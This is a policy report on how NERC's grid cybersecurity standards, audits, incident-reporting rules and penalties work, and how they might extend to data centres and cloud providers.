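NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) assesses whether the standards still provide enough basic protection. It finds that the "bulk of operational technology" used to generate, transmit and balance electricity is now outside the stronger rules for medium- and high-impact systems. The share of grid equipment under those rules has been shrinking for a decade. New wind, solar and battery plants tend to be smaller than the plants they replace, and companies that are not on NERC's registry often operate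 or maintain the new plants remotely.

NERC gives no percentage for this finding in its main discussion. Its vice president for engineering and standards, Soo Jin Kim, used the more cautious phrase "a growing portion" in a statement published by the American Public Power Association. The finding is consistent with FERC's view that most BES Cyber Systems have a low rating. CIP-003 still sets requirements for low-impact systems, so the finding does not mean that most equipment lacks mandatory protection. However, some of the new plants are too small for even those requirements to apply.

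NERC's staff began with 34 risks, asked the industry to rank them, and reduced the list to 22 for a full assessment. They scored each risk for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protections. NERC cautions that these scores rest largely on judgement and are better read as broad categories than as a precise ranking.

The Roadmap's proposals for the standards cover five subjects:

- Multi-factor authentication would become mandatory for people who log in remotely to low-impact systems. CIP-003-11 only suggests it.
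- Encryption and other protections would extend to links between control centres and the plants or substations they control. CIP-012 covers only links between control centres, and NERC fears that hackers who penetrate a telephone company could intercept the rest.
- NERC would give higher priority to its existing project on cloud services.
- A team would assess whether low-impact systems need more of the basic controls, such as inventories and patching.
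- Another assessment would consider minimum security controls for the smaller wind, solar and battery plants that NERC has recently begun to register.

These are recommendations, and each change to a standard would still have to be drafted, balloted and approved. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reported in July that the authentication team had first met in May and that the encryption study had been due to start in June. The two broader assessments were planned for the third quarter.

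Large loads receive much less attention. NERC acknowledges that they are a growing source of risk outside its mandatory security rules, and its survey described two possible attacks. In one, an intruder compromises a data centre's building management or cooling controls and forces it to drop its load. In the other, malware rapidly switches the machines at a 100 MW cryptocurrency site on and off, which trips a neighbouring gas plant. Yet the only recommendation on large loads is to keep monitoring the risk.

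The survey is weak evidence that this is enough. "Large load manipulation" came 13th in the ranking Buchanan presented, behind supply-chain attacks, ransomware and drones. But the survey received only 88 responses, in an industry with about 1,673 registered companies in the United States alone. Of those responses, 43 indicated fatigue with the number of risks. The survey also took place in July 2025, a year before the largest Virginia load loss.

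### When a utility uses a commercial cloud

A data centre can already come under the CIP standards if a utility uses it to run the grid. NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024) defines a control centre to include its "associated data centers". A utility that keeps its control servers in its own building across town must protect them as if they were in the control room.

If the utility instead rents a locked cage in a colocation building, it still has to control access to the cage, check the backgrounds of people who can enter, and patch the servers. The landlord has no duties to NERC. Its cooling plant and generators are outside the standards because CIP-002-8 applies to systems and equipment that the registered company owns. The utility can use its lease to ask for better protection of the cooling, but NERC cannot order the landlord to provide it.

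A commercial cloud is harder to fit into the standards. No CIP requirement forbids or even mentions the cloud. Alrich, who has blogged about the standards since 2013, explains that NERC's drafters wrote most of the current terms between 2010 and 2012 and assumed that a utility's systems would be on its own premises. A cloud provider spreads software across many machines, often in several data centres, and moves it between them. A utility with medium- or high-impact systems would need evidence that every machine involved had complied throughout a three-year audit period. Alrich argues that no provider would agree to produce that much evidence, and that many could not.

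The rules for information are less strict. Since January 2024, revised versions of CIP-004 and CIP-011 have allowed utilities to keep sensitive information about their systems in the cloud. Few have done so, because they are unsure what evidence auditors will want. Low-impact systems can also run in the cloud, since the utility can document its compliance without much help from the provider.

The standards may make some utilities less secure. A service that monitors access to the protected network has to meet more than 50 CIP requirements. Around 2017, an auditor told Alrich about having to make a large utility drop a widely used cloud-based security service for this reason. The replacement ran on the utility's premises and could not use live threat information from around the world. The same problem could arise under CIP-015, because many of the best internal monitoring tools are available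 only in the cloud. If auditors treat those tools as access-monitoring systems, utilities may have to choose weaker products before the October 2028 deadline.

Growth can also force a company out of the cloud. Suppose the wind company had only four of its farms, totalling 1,400 MW, and ran its low-impact control centre on a cloud service. Buying the fifth farm would bring the total to 1,750 MW and raise the centre's rating to medium, so in theory the company would have to build a control room on its own premises. Energy Central's *The second most important “cloud CIP” problem*, also by Alrich, reports that NERC's standard request for evidence lists fewer than 30 types for low-impact systems and more than 300 for medium-impact ones. He expects that some regional bodies would make exceptions rather than insist on the move, which would be unfair to companies elsewhere.

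NERC is considering a separate set of standards for cloud and other third-party systems. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls these the "100-series" and describes them as a more flexible alternative alongside the existing standards. The drafting team has worked on the problem since mid-2024, and in August 2026 it was still collecting informal comments. Alrich would start with a small set of new definitions and a few changes to existing requirements, which he thinks NERC could approve quickly. He earlier estimated that the team's broader approach would take six and a half years, and later came to think even that was optimistic. The virtualization standards due in 2028 will help utilities that run several virtual computers on shared hardware, but obtaining evidence from a cloud provider will still be difficult.

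Any new standard would still place the duty on the utility. Alrich argues that NERC and FERC have no jurisdiction over cloud companies, so he proposes a voluntary security framework for them. The planned registration of computational loads slightly complicates this, since a cloud company that owns a 50 MW site may soon be on NERC's registry. But the company would be registered because of the electricity it uses, and none of its duties would concern the utility software on its servers. That software might need only a few racks in a building far too small to register.

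## Audits, outside attestation and incident reports

A utility has to prove to an auditor that it met NERC's standards, wherever it runs its control software. NERC leaves most of the checking to six regional bodies, including Texas RE and ReliabilityFirst, and FERC's staff also audit several companies a year themselves. Nobody audits data centres this way yet, but the same methods would apply to them under a NERC security standard for data centres.

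### How NERC finds violations

An audit is the most thorough check. Companies that operate the transmission network or balance supply and demand undergo one at least every three years, and the regional bodies audit the rest as often as they think the risk warrants. A spot check covers a few requirements, usually at shorter notice. In a self-certification, a company states whether it complied with particular requirements, and the regional body may ask for proof. An investigation follows a complaint, a serious disturbance or another sign of trouble.

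Companies report most violations themselves. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program* (2025) reports 863 possible violations in the first half of 2025, across all NERC standards, not only those on security. The companies' own controls found nearly 80 per cent of them. A prompt self-report usually counts in a company's favour when the regional body considers a penalty.

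### One audit, from notice to repair

Suppose a regional body audits the wind company described earlier, which has a medium-impact control centre and five low-impact farms. The regional body sends a notice of intent 270 days ahead and a formal notification 90 days ahead. It chooses which requirements to examine by assessing the company's risks, so an audit without findings does not show that the company met every requirement.

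The company submits complete lists of its sites, control systems, firewalls and the people with access. The auditors then pick samples from these lists. For two of the five farms, they might ask for the firewall's current rules, the reason for each rule and the record of the last review. The company uploads these files to a secure online evidence locker.

During the visit, auditors interview the people who do the work, watch them carry out procedures and inspect equipment. *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes much the same routine for FERC's own teams. It also reports a case in which a company had hired a contractor to make sure that its firewall rules were up to date and necessary. The contractor never did the job, the company never checked, and the firewall went on allowing connections that nobody needed. Hiring the contractor did not transfer the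 company's duty.

If auditors found the same thing at a wind farm, they would record a potential violation, and enforcement staff would rate its risk as minimal, moderate or serious. The company would delete the unnecessary rules. In its mitigation plan, it should also cover the three farms outside the sample, explain why nobody noticed the problem, and say how it will prevent a repeat, perhaps by withholding the contractor's fee until the review arrives. The regional body would then verify that the company had done this.

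Companies usually fix violations fairly quickly. Over five years, about 80 per cent of completed mitigation took less than six months from the date of the report, though that figure excludes unfinished work. Less than 10 per cent of the violations that NERC and the regional bodies processed in the first half of 2025 posed more than a minimal risk. According to its *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026), ReliabilityFirst closed about 78 per cent of its cases in the first seven months of 2026 through two simplified procedures for lesser violations.

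### Documents, samples and attempted break-ins

An auditor can test the firewall control in three ways, each of which proves something different.

Documents show that a procedure exists. The wind company might produce a policy requiring a yearly review of firewall rules and a contract assigning the work. The company in FERC's example had arranged for a contractor to do the review, so it might well have passed a check of documents alone.

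Auditors check samples to see whether people followed the procedure. By comparing a firewall's actual rules with the company's list of necessary connections, they can find any rules that should have been removed. How much this proves depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a larger company has 200 firewalls and the auditors examine 20 at random. If ten firewalls contain an unnecessary rule, the auditors have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one firewall does, the chance is 10 per cent, even though one bad firewall is all an intruder needs. A sample of that size is therefore reasonably good at exposing a general breakdown in the process, but is likely to miss an isolated fault.

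Adversarial testing shows whether the control stops a particular intruder. A hired tester would try to reach the turbine controls from outside, and might do so by stealing a maintenance supplier's password and entering through a connection that the company had reviewed, documented and rightly judged necessary. An auditor checking the documents and samples would have found nothing wrong. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another tester with more time might get in.

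The CIP standards rely mainly on documents and samples. CIP-010 requires a vulnerability assessment of medium-impact systems at least every 15 months, but allows the company to do it on paper. High-impact systems also need an active assessment every three years, normally in a test environment. Neither assessment has to include an attempted break-in, and low-impact sites need no assessment at all. One practical reason for caution is that probing old control equipment can crash it. Data centres have a better opportunity for testing, because the owner can test the cooling and backup-power controls in a new hall before any customer's computers depend on them. AI models that can attack a simulated power plant should make such tests cheaper.

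### Whether audits improve security

FERC's 2025 audits found that most security processes and procedures at the audited companies met the mandatory requirements, although potential violations and security risks remained. FERC's staff reached the same general conclusion in 2024. An older report listed 14 principal recommendations, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Staff Provides Lessons Learned from Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard Audits*, whereas the 2025 report has three lessons. The smaller number is not good evidence of progress, because FERC audits only a few companies each year and its staff choose which lessons to publish.

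One of the 2025 lessons shows what an outside auditor can add. Some companies had left small local generators out of the total that determines a control centre's rating. Auditors found companies running more than 500 such units, totalling over 1,700 megavolt-amperes (roughly 1,700 MW), enough to pass the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium rating. A company that rates its control centre too low will not report the missing controls, because it believes they do not apply. A data centre operator could make a similar mistake by leaving its generator controls off a list of grid-facing systems.

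The figures on violations are much harder to interpret. ReliabilityFirst received 532 in 2022, 372 in 2024 and 475 in 2025. A rise could mean that security got worse or that companies got better at noticing their failures, and NERC treats many self-reports as a sign of good internal controls. *Oversight Trends Update*, from WECC, the regional body for the West, adds that new versions of standards affect the numbers. It found that self-reports about security plans for low-impact systems had kept increasing since 2020, mostly because of weak physical security or poor precautions with portable devices such as laptops. The trend does not show whether these weaknesses became more common.

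Security standards account for a large share of violations. Five CIP standards produced more than 800 violations in 2025, while the most-reported operations and planning standard produced 89, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). This is partly because companies perform some security tasks very often. A utility that checks 100 sources of software patches every 35 days makes more than 1,000 checks a year, so three missed checks would be a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. NERC could make its figures more informative by publishing such rates.

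Independent research on the question is sparse, and some of the most relevant comes from another industry. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure tended to have fewer later failures, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This gives some support to the worry that companies forced to invest will buy whatever satisfies the rule. But the study was observational, and protecting patient records in hospitals differs greatly from protecting breakers at utilities.

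No published study appears to have measured whether audited utilities suffer fewer successful intrusions than comparable companies without audits, or how much protection audits add beyond the standard alone. This would be hard to study because successful intrusions into grid controls are rare and the details are usually confidential. A researcher with access to the incident reports could compare control centres just above and just below the 1,500 MW threshold, which are otherwise similar but face very different duties. For data centres, a regulator could collect figures on intrusions before any security duty began, to give later researchers a baseline.

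### The complaint about paperwork

Critics say that audits reward companies for keeping records rather than for being secure. FERC's own report offers some support for this. Auditors found one utility using a cloud service to control its doors and another using one for multi-factor authentication. Neither had a written agreement setting out roles and security controls, and neither could demonstrate compliance with the standards on system configuration and staff. The report does not describe any successful attack on either service. FERC's staff also concede that utilities using the cloud for these functions probably cannot prove compliance, so a utility could fail an audit even if the service is secure.

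Defenders can reply that auditors have no way other than records to check three years of routine work. A dated log, for example, can show whether a company removed a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours last March. A written agreement also matters in an emergency, when the utility and the cloud company need to know who will shut off a compromised account. Auditors also watch demonstrations and visit sites.

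The reply is persuasive for routine tasks, which generate records as they are done. It is weaker when a company has to produce evidence specially for the auditor, or when the auditor has to judge whether a control would stop a capable attacker. A rule for data centres could reduce the problem by accepting records that machines generate automatically, and by requiring penetration tests of the few systems that can shed a large load.

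### Who pays the assessor

Data centres already undergo many private audits, so operators may question the need for a public one. The main alternatives are SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, a US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

| | NERC audit | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Regional body | Accounting firm | Certification body | Accredited assessment firm |
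| Who selects and pays the assessor | Regulator, from fees that electricity users ultimately pay | The company under examination | The company under examination | The cloud provider |
| What it covers | Requirements that the regional body selects | Controls that the company describes | A management system within a boundary that the company sets | A cloud service offered to federal agencies |
| Attempted break-in | Not required | Not required | Not required | Traditionally required |
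| Consequence of failure | Repairs and possible penalties | An unfavourable report to customers | Loss of the certificate | No approval for federal use, or loss of it |

An assessor that depends on a company for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Professional rules, accreditation and the risk to its reputation discourage leniency, but how strongly they do so has to be tested. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about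 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

Cybersecurity is harder to measure than smoke, so the random checks might work less well. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results cannot be attributed to the payment rule alone. It is still good evidence that a regulator can keep using private assessors and get more honest results by choosing and paying them itself.

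Public auditors have ties to industry too. ReliabilityFirst's risk and compliance committee, which discusses confidential enforcement matters in closed session, has four independent members and three from industry: one each from the grid operator MISO, the utility group FirstEnergy and the power cooperative Buckeye Power. The industry members bring useful expertise, and the tie is less direct than when a company pays its own auditor, but regulated companies still have a say in overseeing enforcement.

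Private reports also have a weakness in shared buildings. A SOC 2 report can leave out controls that a supplier operates, so a cloud company's report may exclude the landlord's cooling plant. A customer then has to obtain the landlord's report and check that it includes the cooling controls and covers the same period. Either report may be Type 1, which assesses the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over several months and is much stronger evidence.

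Even so, a regulator could save work by accepting a good Type 2 report on staff vetting and door access, and reserving its own auditors for backup power, cooling and the links between companies. Public auditors are already busy. ReliabilityFirst's August 2026 papers show that NERC, in its recent campaign to register smaller wind, solar and battery plants, sent notices to 322 companies that were not previously on the registry.

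### Reporting an intrusion under CIP-008

Incident reporting is a separate duty from passing an audit. An audit concerns a company's precautions, while an incident report warns others about an attack that may reach them next. A company that meets every security requirement could still have to report an attack.

CIP-008 covers high- and medium-impact systems. A utility must report an incident that compromises or disrupts a system performing a grid reliability task, the electronic perimeter around covered systems, or the systems that control and monitor access to covered systems. It must report to CISA and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a NERC body that circulates warnings to the industry, within one hour of determining that the incident is reportable. It must also report attempts to compromise these systems by the end of the next calendar day, using its own written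 criteria for what counts as an attempt. It must send an update within seven days of learning more about the attacker's method, the depth of the intrusion or the effect on operations.

The one-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company concludes that one has occurred. A utility that takes three weeks to understand a strange login has therefore not missed the deadline, though an auditor might ask why it took so long.

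The duty to report attempts dates from a 2018 FERC order. The earlier rule covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a reliability task, and NERC recorded none in 2015 or 2016. FERC contrasted this with the 59 energy-sector incidents that a federal team responded to in 2016. Some of those probably involved oil and gas companies, but the difference was large enough to suggest that the earlier rule was too narrow. NERC now sends FERC an annual report on cyber security incidents and filed one in March 2025 (NERC (2025)).

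Neither version of the rule would help much if an intruder attacked a data centre. The local utility would see a sudden loss of demand, but CIP-008 concerns the utility's own systems. If the intrusion took place entirely on the data centre's network, the utility might never learn that the loss was deliberate.

### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could fill part of that gap, but it leaves CISA to define which companies must report. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to complete it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Utilities already have to report incidents to CISA under CIP-008, although Mascellino writes that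 only federal civilian agencies have to do so for now.

| | CIP-008 | CIRCIA, as CISA proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Owners and operators of high- and medium-impact grid systems | Larger companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and some smaller ones |
| Successful intrusion | Within one hour of determining that it is reportable | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a substantial incident occurred |
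| Failed attempt | By the end of the next day | No report |
| Ransom payment | No separate duty | Within 24 hours of payment |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Final rule under review |

Large data centre companies would probably fall within the proposed rule. It would cover a company in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceeded the federal size limit for a small business in its industry or met a separate test for its sector. A big cloud provider clearly belongs to the information technology sector, and a large AI developer would find it hard to deny that it does too. A colocation landlord might say that it is a property company, but that would probably not exempt it, because commercial facilities are also one of the 16 sectors.

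The final version may be narrower. Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer companies and fit better with other reporting laws. CISA held town halls in June to collect more views, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) treat these meetings as a possible guide to the changes in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. The text sent to the White House is not public, and which companies it covers was still among the open issues in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

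The complaint about duplicate reporting is reasonable. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Most data centre operators have fewer overlapping duties than utilities do, so for them the rule would mainly add a report where none is required today. International operators would also have to meet British and EU deadlines.

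Under the proposed definition, a substantial incident includes a serious loss of confidentiality, a disruption of services, or a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operational systems. The theft of valuable model weights would probably qualify, although it falls outside every grid standard. An attack that shut down cooling and halted customers' work would also qualify. It is less clear whether the definition would cover an intruder switching a site to its generators for ten minutes while the computers kept running, because the operator might see no serious effect on its own systems. A load loss caused by a faulty power line, as in July 2026, would not count as a cyber incident.

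CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline is also too long for the grid. PJM brought the July imbalance under control in nine minutes, so grid operators would need a phone call from the data centre within minutes. An intruder who had taken over a shared maintenance supplier could reach many other sites within three days, so the supplier's other customers would need a warning within hours. The CIRCIA report would still arrive in time to help investigators work out what had happened and to alert companies that the intruder had not yet reached.

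## Penalties and other sanctions

NERC's regional body can propose a penalty when an audit or a company's own report shows a violation. The legal maximum is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2026, current to 13 August). Agencies normally raise such limits every year for inflation, but FERC's figure dates from January 2025. The Federal Maritime Commission also kept its 2025 levels, and it explained in the Federal Register (2026) that White House budget officials had told it to do so because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026.

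At about $1.58 million a day, one violation lasting 30 days could cost a company $47.5 million. The best-known security settlement under NERC's standards was $10 million for 127 violations.

### From violation to penalty

NERC's drafters give each requirement a risk factor (lower, medium or high) based on how much violating it could harm the grid. They also define up to four severity levels based on how far a company fell short of the requirement, such as how late it completed a review. Enforcement staff then consider how much risk the violation posed and how long it lasted.

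The regional body sets a base penalty and then adjusts it. ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022) explains that a company can earn a reduction by helping the regional body's staff find the full extent of the problem, and that a lack of cooperation can count against it. Prompt reporting of the violation also weighs in the company's favour, while a record of similar violations weighs against it.

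The city of Homestead, Florida, which runs its own small utility, is a simple example from outside the security standards. On 24 September 2018 it broke a rule on balancing electricity supply and demand. The rule had a medium risk factor, and the breach was of the lowest severity. It lasted one day, and the city reported it ten days later. Homestead settled for $22,000 without admitting or denying the violation (NERC (2019)). That is about 1.4 per cent of today's maximum penalty for a single day.

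According to FERC's *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008), a case begins when the regional body's staff send the company a notice of the alleged violation and proposed penalty. The company can accept it, contest it or negotiate a settlement. NERC then files a notice of penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. FERC can change or cancel a penalty, but it usually lets settlements stand.

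FERC can also bring a case itself. Under its Penalty Guidelines, FERC looks mainly at the harm or risk of harm. It then considers senior managers' involvement, the company's history and compliance efforts, and whether the company reported the violation and cooperated. Steptoe applied these guidelines to the 1,500 MW load loss in Virginia in July 2024. It estimated a $17.5 million penalty for a company found responsible for such a loss under a standard meant to prevent it. A solid compliance programme could cut that by half or more.

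The estimate probably overstates what any one data centre company would have paid, because the lost load was spread over many sites and presumably several owners. FERC would also need at least 12 days of violation, or several violations, to reach $17.5 million without exceeding the daily maximum. This requirement would be easy to meet, since a badly chosen protection setting may be in place for months before a fault reveals it.

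A company that FERC penalises directly can insist on a court case. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion for Alleged Capacity Market* (2026), the company can choose a hearing within the agency, or it can let FERC assess the penalty promptly and then decline to pay. If it declines, FERC must sue in a federal district court, which considers the facts and the law afresh. This protects companies from an overconfident regulator, but it also gives FERC a reason to settle.

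FERC sometimes seeks very large sums. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient to pay a civil penalty of $722 million and to return about $410 million, plus interest, to two grid operators (FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions*). But that case concerned market fraud, and FERC could calculate how much money the company had wrongly received, which it could not do for a missing password control.

### What companies have paid

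On 25 January 2019, NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations, or about $79,000 per violation. At today's maximum, the penalty could have reached $201 million even if each violation had lasted only one day. The settlement also committed the company to increase training and oversight, restructure roles, and adopt new compliance tools, Utility Dive reported.

Other security settlements from the same year were much smaller. In June 2019, a group of related companies in the Southeast admitted to CIP violations and agreed to pay $775,000 (NERC 2019). A settlement that December was for $115,000 (NERC, *Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty Consolidated Spreadsheet*, 2019).

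Some violations that look serious result in no penalty. White & Case describes a Texas company that had been violating CIP-002, the standard on identifying and rating control systems, since it became enforceable on 1 July 2016. The company was still drafting its identifications when FERC closed the case in September 2019. At today's maximum, the penalty for one violation lasting more than three years would be almost $1.9 billion, but the company paid nothing. It had no relevant earlier violations, and it had set up a compliance committee and trained its staff.

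Utilities also face penalties under the operations and planning standards, which are separate from the security standards. Orange and Rockland paid $102,000 in 2025 after an internal review found inconsistent equipment ratings at 17 facilities (Certrec's *Orange and Rockland Utilities, Inc. (ORU) Assessed a Penalty of $102,000*). Entergy, a larger utility, settled for $1.25 million. The regional body said Entergy's staff had ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power, according to RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* (2026). Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* finds that penalties under these standards are rising, both per violation and in total.

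Even these cases are unusual, because regional bodies close most violations without a fine, through the simplified procedures for lesser risks.

This leniency makes sense because the Federal Power Act requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of timely efforts to fix it, and few violations pose more than a minimal risk. Regulators also depend on companies to report their own violations, and companies would have a strong reason to stop looking for late patches if each one brought a million-dollar penalty.

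The leniency is harder to defend when a company keeps making the same mistakes. In *Duke Redux*, grid security campaigner Michael Mabee identified the company in the $10 million case as a repeat violator that had paid $5,000 in 2010 for breaking the same security requirements.

### The dispute over names

NERC's public notice of the $10 million penalty did not name the company. Within a week, Sobczak and Behr (2019) identified it as Duke Energy in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, citing several industry sources. NERC does name companies that break its other standards, and it named Duke's Florida subsidiary in a later notice.

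Duke's spokesman told Utility Dive that disclosure could create physical and cybersecurity risks for the industry. An attacker might learn from a name and a list of violated standards which utility has weak passwords or unpatched machines. A company with 127 violations may also have others that nobody has found.

Mabee (2019) argued in *Duke Energy Notice of Penalty Docket Shut Down!* that people have a right to know which companies endanger them and whether regulation is working. He had a point, particularly about regulation, since outsiders could connect the 2010 and 2019 cases only because the company's name had leaked.

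FERC released the names of some violators under the Freedom of Information Act. In FERC's *Notice of Intent to Release* (2019), an official agreed to name one company because its violations were administrative, it had fixed them, an audit had since taken place, and significant time had passed. In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a general rule to disclose the company's name, the standard violated and the penalty amount, but not the technical details.

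Five trade associations objected that such information "can benefit malicious actors". Staff reversed their position in 2020, and NERC stopped publishing even the redacted notices, Utility Dive reported. Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence what the largest CIP penalty has been since then, or whether security penalties have risen as other penalties have.

Security is a much better reason to delay publishing a penalty than to keep it secret permanently. Once a company has repaired a fault and an auditor has checked the repair, the company's name and the size of the penalty are of little use to an attacker. FERC's reasoning in the 2019 letter would have worked well enough as a general rule.

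Publicising penalties could matter more for data centres than for utilities, because tenants can move to another data centre while households usually can't choose whose power lines serve them. The three computational-load standards are not CIP standards, so NERC would presumably name anyone it penalised under them. If it later wrote a security standard for data centres and kept the penalties confidential, tenants would have to demand disclosure in their leases.

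### Penalties compared with costs and revenue

Operators rarely publish what one control costs or what one site earns, so comparing the two requires some assumptions. Based on the earlier figures for racks and cooling, a 300 MW AI computing facility holds at most about 180,000 chips. If each chip earns $2 an hour, that many would bring in $360,000 an hour, or about $8.6 million a day and $3.2 billion a year. The comparison also assumes that the missing control is multi-factor authentication for suppliers who log in to the cooling and backup-power systems, and that it costs $500,000 to install.

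| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Multiple of the control's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIP settlement, December 2019 | $115,000 | 19 minutes | 0.2 |
| Record CIP settlement, January 2019 | $10 million | 28 hours | 20 |
| Steptoe's estimate for a 1,500 MW loss | $17.5 million | 2 days | 35 |
| One violation for 30 days at the maximum | $47.5 million | 5.5 days | 95 |

A company that cared only about fines would install the control if

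cost of the control < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

A $10 million penalty would justify the expense only if the chance of incurring it exceeded 5 per cent. For a month of penalties at the maximum, a chance of about 1 per cent would be enough. The ordinary settlement would not justify the expense even if the company were certain to pay it.

Small penalties are stronger than they look, because a company that pays one must still install the control, so waiting only postpones the cost. If the company can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, delaying a $500,000 purchase for three years saves it about $124,000, which is close to the ordinary settlement. But a company that goes without $1 million a year of security monitoring for three years permanently saves $3 million. Small fines are therefore least effective for duties that need permanent staff.

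The revenue figure may also overstate the penalised company's income, because NERC would penalise the registered owner or operator, which may be a landlord that collects only rent. If the rent were a tenth of what the chips earned, the landlord would need 55 days to earn enough to cover a month of maximum penalties. Halving the assumed price per chip would also double every earning time in the table.

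The owner has reasons to buy security apart from fines, since an intruder who stopped the computers for an hour would cost this site more than three times the ordinary settlement. Penalties matter most for controls that mainly protect outsiders. For these controls, economists would usually set the fine at the harm to outsiders divided by the chance of catching the violation. If the harm were $20 million and regulators caught one violation in four, the fine would be $80 million.

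FERC could impose that sum for a single violation that lasted 51 days. The main obstacle to deterrence is that regulators rarely impose penalties close to the statutory maximum. Congress could tie the maximum to a company's turnover, as EU law does, but this would make little difference if settlements stayed at $115,000.

### Sanctions other than fines

Each day's delay in opening the same 300 MW site would cost about $8.6 million in revenue, more than five times the maximum daily penalty for one violation. The power to delay a site's opening or expansion could therefore be a much stronger sanction than a fine, though it is also easier to misuse.

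A compliance order is the mildest alternative. FERC can order a registered company to meet a standard, and can go to court if the company refuses. The order can specify the repair and a deadline. Regulators can credibly threaten to issue one because it leaves customers' computers running, but it adds little to what the company was already required to do. They could strengthen it by requiring the company to pay an outside assessor to report on its progress.

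Refusing to supply electricity to a site works best before it opens, when no hospital or bank depends on it. NERC registration is a duty rather than a licence, so NERC could not simply withhold it to keep a site offline. The authority to refuse service would more likely come from the site's connection agreement with the utility. For example, the utility could test whether the cooling controls are separated from the internet and decline to supply electricity until the site passed. The test would have to be clear and quick, because a utility that delayed a site by a month over a disputed control might face a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could also avoid the sanction by running the site on its own turbines.

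Threatening a site with disconnection is much harder once it is operating. The grid could handle the disconnection of a campus as large as New Carlisle if the operator reduced its load gradually and power plants had time to adjust, but an abrupt disconnection would cause the disturbance that the rules are meant to prevent. Either way, the tenants would lose their computing, although they may have done nothing wrong. A regulator would probably disconnect a site only if an intruder had control of its equipment or was about to gain it, and operators know this.

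Refusing power for expansion is a more believable threat than cutting off halls already in use. Developers often open large campuses one hall at a time, so a utility could keep supplying the existing halls but refuse power to the next one until the operator fixed the problem. The operator would lose revenue every day the new hall was delayed, while current customers would be unaffected. This would not work if the operator had no plans to expand the campus. A company that had received a faster grid connection in return for security promises could also lose its place in the queue, but only until the site was connected.

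Exclusion from government contracts threatens only companies that want such work, chiefly the large cloud providers. Under federal rules, exclusion is meant to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish past conduct, so a company that has fixed the fault has a good argument against being excluded. An agency that runs its services on a provider's computers may also be unable to switch quickly. The threat is probably most credible for new contracts and for smaller suppliers that the government can replace.

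Personal liability would reach the people who decide how much to spend on security. CIP-003 already requires each company to name a senior manager responsible for compliance, but NERC's penalties fall on the company. The Federal Power Act allows criminal prosecution of people who knowingly and wilfully break it, though that would be difficult to prove for a missed patch or a weak password. Prosecutors have had more success with concealment. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and hiding a crime after hackers stole customers' data.

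Holding the named manager personally liable for every breach of a standard could punish someone whose directors had refused the money needed to comply. It could also deter good candidates from the job, and fear of prosecution could discourage the self-reports on which NERC relies. A narrower rule would require a senior executive to sign a yearly statement that the site's grid-facing systems have specified controls, with personal penalties for knowingly signing a false one. An executive could avoid those penalties by reporting truthfully, even if a control was missing.

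## Laws that regulate data centres as essential services

Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore take an essential-service approach, in which a law covers a facility because other people depend on its service, regardless of its potential effect on the grid. NERC, by contrast, can register and penalise a company only because of that potential effect.

A law that regulates data centres as essential services can cover sites that electricity grid rules may not. A campus that runs on its own gas turbines is probably beyond NERC's powers, but a hospital that keeps its records there depends on it as much as on any other data centre. The regulator can also require backup cooling or a rehearsed recovery plan, because customers lose their service whether a cyberattack or a broken cooling pump stops the computers.

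The approach works less well for a facility with no outside customers, such as a 200 MW site that only trains one company's models. A thief might want the model weights, and the site's sudden disconnection could disturb the local electricity network, but closing it for a week would not disrupt any bank or hospital.

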